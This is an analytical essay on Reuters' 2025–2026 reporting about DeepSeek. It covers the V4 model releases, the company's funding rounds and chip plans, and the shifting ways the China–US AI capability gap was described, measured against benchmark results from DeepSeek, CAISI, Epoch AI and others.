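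The claim about Nvidia and AMD is less certain. Both declined to comment, and nothing at the launch showed what they had or hadn't received. The headline also made the exclusion sound more important than it was, because DeepSeek had itself tested some of V4's software on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's engineers could download the model on the day of release. Ben Bajarin, who heads a research firm, told Reuters that the effect on Nvidia and AMD would be "minimal". He also thought the exclusion was probably part of a Chinese government strategy, but Reuters said it could not determine the reason.

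In the same article, the US official who was the source for the Blackwell story predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei's chips. In April, Huawei, rather than DeepSeek, made a more limited version of that claim.

### The models after the preview

DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro on 13 August 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), another Reuters reprint, reports that the company would raise its prices for developers and charge different rates at peak and off-peak times. Peak pricing suggests that DeepSeek was short of computing capacity at busy hours. The new pricing is also a notable change for a company that had become famous for its low prices.

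V4.1-Flash, from the lower-cost line, followed on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters and can interpret images, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). It is smaller than V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, but not much smaller than V3 or R1. On 17 October DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, which costs less to use because it gives shorter answers. DeepSeek called this a "minor update", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Rolls Out Faster, Cheaper AI Model, Opens Search Tools to Developers* (2026). Reuters also covered a Chinese group's independent safety tests, which found the October version safer than earlier V4 models but still with gaps in its controls, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

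In November and early December, DeepSeek released tools and code but no new model. Liang told investors in September that the company was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion, according to a report that 鉅亨網 summarised. Given what happened to R2, it would be unwise to predict either model's release date or name.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

In its February 2025 exclusive, Reuters quoted Liang's 2024 remark to a Chinese outlet that "Our problem has never been funding." Liang said the problem was the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026, and Reuters reported the change accurately.

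In early June, unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek would raise about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. They expected the deal to close within a couple of weeks, according to Telecompaper's *DeepSeek to raise USD 7.4 billion in first-ever external funding round*. The deal had closed by 17 June. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) put the total at more than 50 billion yuan and the valuation at more than $50 billion, which made DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup.

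Reuters reported in July that DeepSeek was already planning a second funding round at a valuation of about $74 billion. That round raised nearly $16 billion in October and brought in powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

China's company register allows a rough check on the valuation. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million yuan to 19.92 million in the second round, 鉅亨網 reported in November, so the new capital makes up 17.4% of the total. If $16 billion bought 17.4% of the company, DeepSeek was worth about $76 billion before the round and $92 billion after it. The $76 billion is very close to Reuters' figure, if Reuters meant the value before the new money and the investors received all of the new registered capital.

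Reuters probably did better on fundraising than on launches because its sources could know more about funding rounds. Two weeks before a round closes, the investors and their lawyers have seen most of the terms. A release date depends on whether the model turns out well enough, and DeepSeek can change it without telling anyone.

### The chip exclusives

In July 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek was developing its own inference chip. DZRH News carried the full story as *Exclusive-China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026). Three people said the work was at an early stage and that DeepSeek was talking to chip designers, memory companies and foundries, which make chips that other companies design. One of them said the effort had begun about a year earlier. Two said DeepSeek was recruiting chip engineers without advertising the jobs publicly. DeepSeek did not respond to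 Reuters.

The plan makes commercial sense because a chip designed around DeepSeek's own models could run them more cheaply and make the company less dependent on both Nvidia and Huawei. Chen (2026) reports in *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* that Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival, was also looking at making chips. Reuters noted that a competitive chip usually takes years and a lot of money to design. It also noted that American rules keep Chinese designers out of the most advanced foreign foundries and have cut China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that inference chips need.

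Reuters repeated the report in August without adding to it, and DeepSeek's most visible work on chips since then has been its code for Huawei's chips. Neither fact is strong evidence against the exclusive, since a project at an early stage in July would have produced few visible results by December.

The experience of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gives some idea of how long such a project can take. It began hiring chip staff in earnest in 2022, and in June 2024 Reuters reported that it was working with the American designer Broadcom and would use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. By February 2026 it still had no chip on the market and was apparently negotiating with a different manufacturer, Samsung. Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026), in *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*, reported that month that ByteDance expected sample chips by the end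 of March and planned to make at least 100,000 inference chips during the year.

A ByteDance spokesperson called the information about the project "inaccurate" but did not say which part. Such a vague denial is weak evidence against the whole story, but it is a good reason not to treat the production figures as settled. Samsung declined to comment. The article's spending figure may be more informative. One source said ByteDance had budgeted more than 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) for AI-related purchases in 2026, nearly as much as DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds combined.

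### From national champion to one of several

Reuters' February 2025 article on R2 presented DeepSeek as the Chinese state's favourite AI company. At least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies said they had started using its models. Liang had represented the AI industry at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, chosen ahead of the leaders of better-known companies. The article mentioned Baidu and Tencent mainly as large companies that had adopted DeepSeek's models. It did not mention Alibaba or three younger companies that develop their own models, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax.

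Reuters had changed its view by the time V4 launched fourteen months later. In the version CP24 printed, Reuters wrote that DeepSeek had become a national champion a year earlier but that "its lead has evaporated". It blamed a "slew of competitive offerings from domestic rivals" without naming any, and gave no test result or usage figure to show that DeepSeek had lost ground.

Reuters was probably right about the models, though. In August, in the story AsiaOne reprinted, it wrote more cautiously that competitors had "challenged" DeepSeek's early lead, and this time it named Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, it advertised better scores than Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, as China Economic Review noted, and it would hardly have chosen those models for comparison if they were far behind. In November 鉅亨網 reported that Kimi, DeepSeek and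 Zhipu together received nearly 90% of what American companies spent on open-weight models.

"Evaporated" is still too strong if it means that DeepSeek no longer mattered much to its competitors. In the same launch story, Reuters attributed 9% falls in the shares of both Zhipu and MiniMax to V4's release. Investors who thought DeepSeek had become an ordinary competitor would have had little reason to sell. Two months later, other investors made DeepSeek the most valuable AI startup in China.

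Some of DeepSeek's competitors also invest in it or prepare for its releases. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to prepare for V4, according to a report by The Information that cited five people and that Reuters relayed in April. By November, Tencent was also a DeepSeek shareholder.

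## How Reuters described the gap between Chinese and American AI

Reuters wrote in April 2026 that DeepSeek's lead had "evaporated", referring to its lead over Chinese rivals. Reuters' wording on the separate question of how DeepSeek compared with American companies kept changing.

On 27 January 2025, Carew and colleagues wrote about the gap mostly in the past tense. They recalled "widespread disappointment in China" after Baidu released its answer to ChatGPT, and wrote that the "apparent quality" of DeepSeek's models had changed this view. "Apparent" was a sensible hedge a week after R1's release, when the story's main evidence of quality was praise from Silicon Valley executives.

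A month later, on 25 February, Reuters dropped the hedge and wrote in its own voice that R1 had "outperformed many Western competitors". It also credited DeepSeek with "achieving parity with more expensively built models". It named none of the competitors and gave no test scores.

The first statement was true, however. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model of June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. R1 scores 139, well above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (130) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (135). It is slightly below o3-mini (141) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142), which Anthropic released the day before Reuters' story, but the margins of error overlap. "Parity" was therefore a fair word for the models that people could use that month. OpenAI had already announced a much stronger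 model, o3 (147), which it released in April.

By June 2025, Reuters was presenting parity as DeepSeek's own claim, describing the company as "claiming" that its reasoning models were "on par with or better than" the leading American ones. It also reported "growing skepticism in Washington" that DeepSeek's capabilities "may have been exaggerated". Reuters summarized the officials' views without quoting anyone or citing a test result.

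Attributing the claim was an improvement, but it cast doubt on R1's abilities, which were much harder to exaggerate than its costs or chips because anyone could download the model and test it. A better objection was that the claim was out of date. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142 on Epoch's index, while o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 147 and 146.

In February 2026 Reuters wrote, again in its own voice, that DeepSeek's models of early 2025 had "rivaled some of the best offerings from the U.S." This is probably the most accurate of the phrases, because "rivaled" and "some" make it a modest claim. But the story was about a new model, and the phrase described models that were then a year old. V3.2, DeepSeek's latest release at the time, scored 145, against 152 for GPT-5.2 and 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, both released within two weeks of it.

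In a later article, reprinted by CP24, Reuters reported DeepSeek's claim that the Pro version of its V4 model beat other open models on world knowledge and trailed only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What "the gap" can mean

Reuters seldom specified which gap it meant. The word can refer to test scores, months of delay, price, computing power or number of users, and China can be ahead on one of these while behind on another.

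DeepSeek looks best on price. In *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, Gordon (2026) reported for Fortune that V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. Those American models were stronger, however. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price, and counted only the tasks that both had solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. DeepSeek therefore had a price advantage for equal work, but it was much smaller than the seven- or eightfold difference in list prices.

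China is furthest behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3.1 took 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which came out the same month, is about eighteen times as many, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. The difference in ability was much smaller than that on any reasonable reading. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, attributed the narrowing gap partly to efficiency. American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts thought this was not the only explanation.

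The figures for DeepSeek's use seem to conflict because they count different things. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, but ranked DeepSeek behind American developers in adoption. Reuters wrote in April 2026 that DeepSeek's models were among the most used on international platforms for open models. These findings can all be true, because downloads grew from a low base and platforms for open models don't count people who use ChatGPT.

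A lag in months measures how much earlier an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. A six-month lag means a larger difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly than when progress is slow.

### V4's world-knowledge claim

The claim in the second paragraph of Reuters' launch story rests on tests of short factual questions, which a model must answer from memory. The table gives results that *DeepSeek-V4* reports for this and other kinds of tasks. Kimi K2.6 is Moonshot's open-weight model. Scores are percentages, except for the rating in the last row.

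| Test | V4-Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (short facts) | 57.9 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37.7 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.5 | 89.6 | 88.8 | no score | 91.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 55.4 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
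| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 38.3 | 24.0 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (agent work by command line) | 67.9 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 1554 | 1482 | 1619 | 1674 | 1314 |

The claim that V4-Pro trailed only Gemini is correct for short factual questions. V4-Pro came second on both the English and Chinese versions of the test. It scored 84.4 to Gemini's 85.9 on the Chinese version but was almost 18 points behind on the English one, a gap that "trailing only" doesn't convey. The claim also depends on a narrow meaning of knowledge. V4-Pro was behind all three American models on Humanity's Last Exam and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA it was also 0.4 points behind Kimi, although DeepSeek described V4-Pro as marginally ahead.

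The models' ranking varies across the other rows. V4-Pro led on contest-style programming problems but trailed Kimi and two of the three American models on changes to real software. In mathematics, it beat Claude on Apex but lost to Gemini by more than 22 points. It trailed GPT-5.4 by seven points on Terminal-Bench.

The agent results matter most here because Reuters also relayed DeepSeek's statement that V4 was particularly suited to agent work. DeepSeek itself described V4-Pro as "slightly worse than frontier closed models" at such tasks. In its story, Reuters reported how V4-Pro ranked at recalling facts but gave no score for agent work.

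Reuters also omitted DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap. DeepSeek wrote in its summary of V4's reasoning results that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Gordon quoted this estimate on launch day. He also noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 that same week, so DeepSeek's table compared V4 with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best.

### How far behind, by other people's tests

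Within a week, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4-Pro 52 points on the independent testing firm's index of overall ability. GPT-5.5 had 60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had 57 each. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and one from the phone maker Xiaomi, also scored higher than V4-Pro, with 54 each.

CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May and put the lag at about eight months. Its method comes from school testing, with AI models as the students and test tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

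1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by fitting them to its results, and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. V4-Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

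CAISI noticed that V4-Pro did better on the tests DeepSeek had reported, where it matched American models about two months old. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not used, two of which are not public. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on it, though it also prevents outsiders from checking it. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

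The eight-month gap still depends on CAISI's decision to weight five subjects equally. V4-Pro's results in two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, rest on one test each. It scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% in cybersecurity, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks, and 46% to 79% in abstract reasoning. In mathematics, V4-Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests, so someone who wanted a model for mathematics could reasonably call the gap small.

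CAISI's role in the US government also raises a question about its independence. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of 19 tests, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

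An agency with that mandate has a reason to find a large gap, but its results agree fairly well with those of people who don't have that mandate. On Epoch's index, V3.1 scored 139 when GPT-5 scored 150, so "far behind", a politician's phrase, was not wildly exaggerated. CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it reported that V4-Pro was usually the cheaper model, although in 2025 it had found that an American model did similar work for 35% less.

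Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag are lower than CAISI's figure. It calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. It found an average lag of four months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones since January 2026. The four-month figure is based on whichever open-weight model was strongest at the time, which often wasn't V4-Pro. All of these estimates, including DeepSeek's own, put the Chinese models behind.

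### Too close to DeepSeek, or too close to Washington

Critics could say this coverage overstated China's progress by repeating companies' claims. The April story is their best evidence. Reuters had a technical report in which DeepSeek ranked V4-Pro on some two dozen tests and conceded a lag of several months. It printed one of the most flattering rankings and left out the concession. Attributing the ranking to DeepSeek didn't tell readers that DeepSeek had also made a less favourable claim. Reuters could not have used CAISI's evaluation of V4, which came out a week later. But CAISI had already reported in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, lagged behind the American leaders, and a sentence on that would have given readers some perspective.

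The opposite criticism is that Reuters described Chinese AI from Washington's point of view. In June 2025 it reported that officials suspected DeepSeek's abilities were exaggerated, but it gave no measurements of those abilities. In February 2026 it attributed the importance of DeepSeek's models to "concerns in Washington that China could catch up in the AI race", and called Nvidia's best chips the "crown jewels" of American AI semiconductors. It quoted two former White House officials and the Chinese embassy, but no one who tests models.

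Describing AI competition as a race misleads readers even when the facts are right. A race has a single ranking, so the comparison hides the possibility that a country leads on price but trails on agent work. It also implies that any gain for China is a loss for America. Yet American companies could use R1 for free, and Zhao's study of share prices found that those likely to benefit from cheaper models gained value when R1 appeared.

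Reuters has a partial defence, because export controls are American policy and a story about whether they work has to explain what American officials fear. Other outlets also used the race metaphor, often more strongly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight", and Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described the two countries as "racing".

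Both criticisms are fair, and both arise because Reuters treated the gap as a matter of opinion, to be settled by quoting the right people, when it could have cited a test. But five stories are a small part of Reuters' coverage of Chinese AI, so this judgment applies only to the wording of those stories.

### The figures in late 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 renewed debate about the size of the gap. The model beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the gap was six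 months, and at least four, because the model probably does better on tests than in practice. He added that "the months are denser now", apparently meaning that AI advances more in each month than it used to.

Government testers were closer to the second view. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models at cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

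By autumn the difference in scores was small. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on Artificial Analysis's index on 26 October, three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a story in South Korea's Electronic Times. DeepSeek came second on a test of cybersecurity, an area where CAISI had found V4-Pro weak in the spring. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". China Daily is a state newspaper and has as much reason to find a small gap as CAISI has to find a large one. A gap of that size could also still mean a delay of months, as V4-Pro's mathematics scores showed.

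American companies released new models in November, after both reports. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This forecast doesn't contradict October's scores, but a nine-month lag would return the gap to roughly where CAISI had put it in May.
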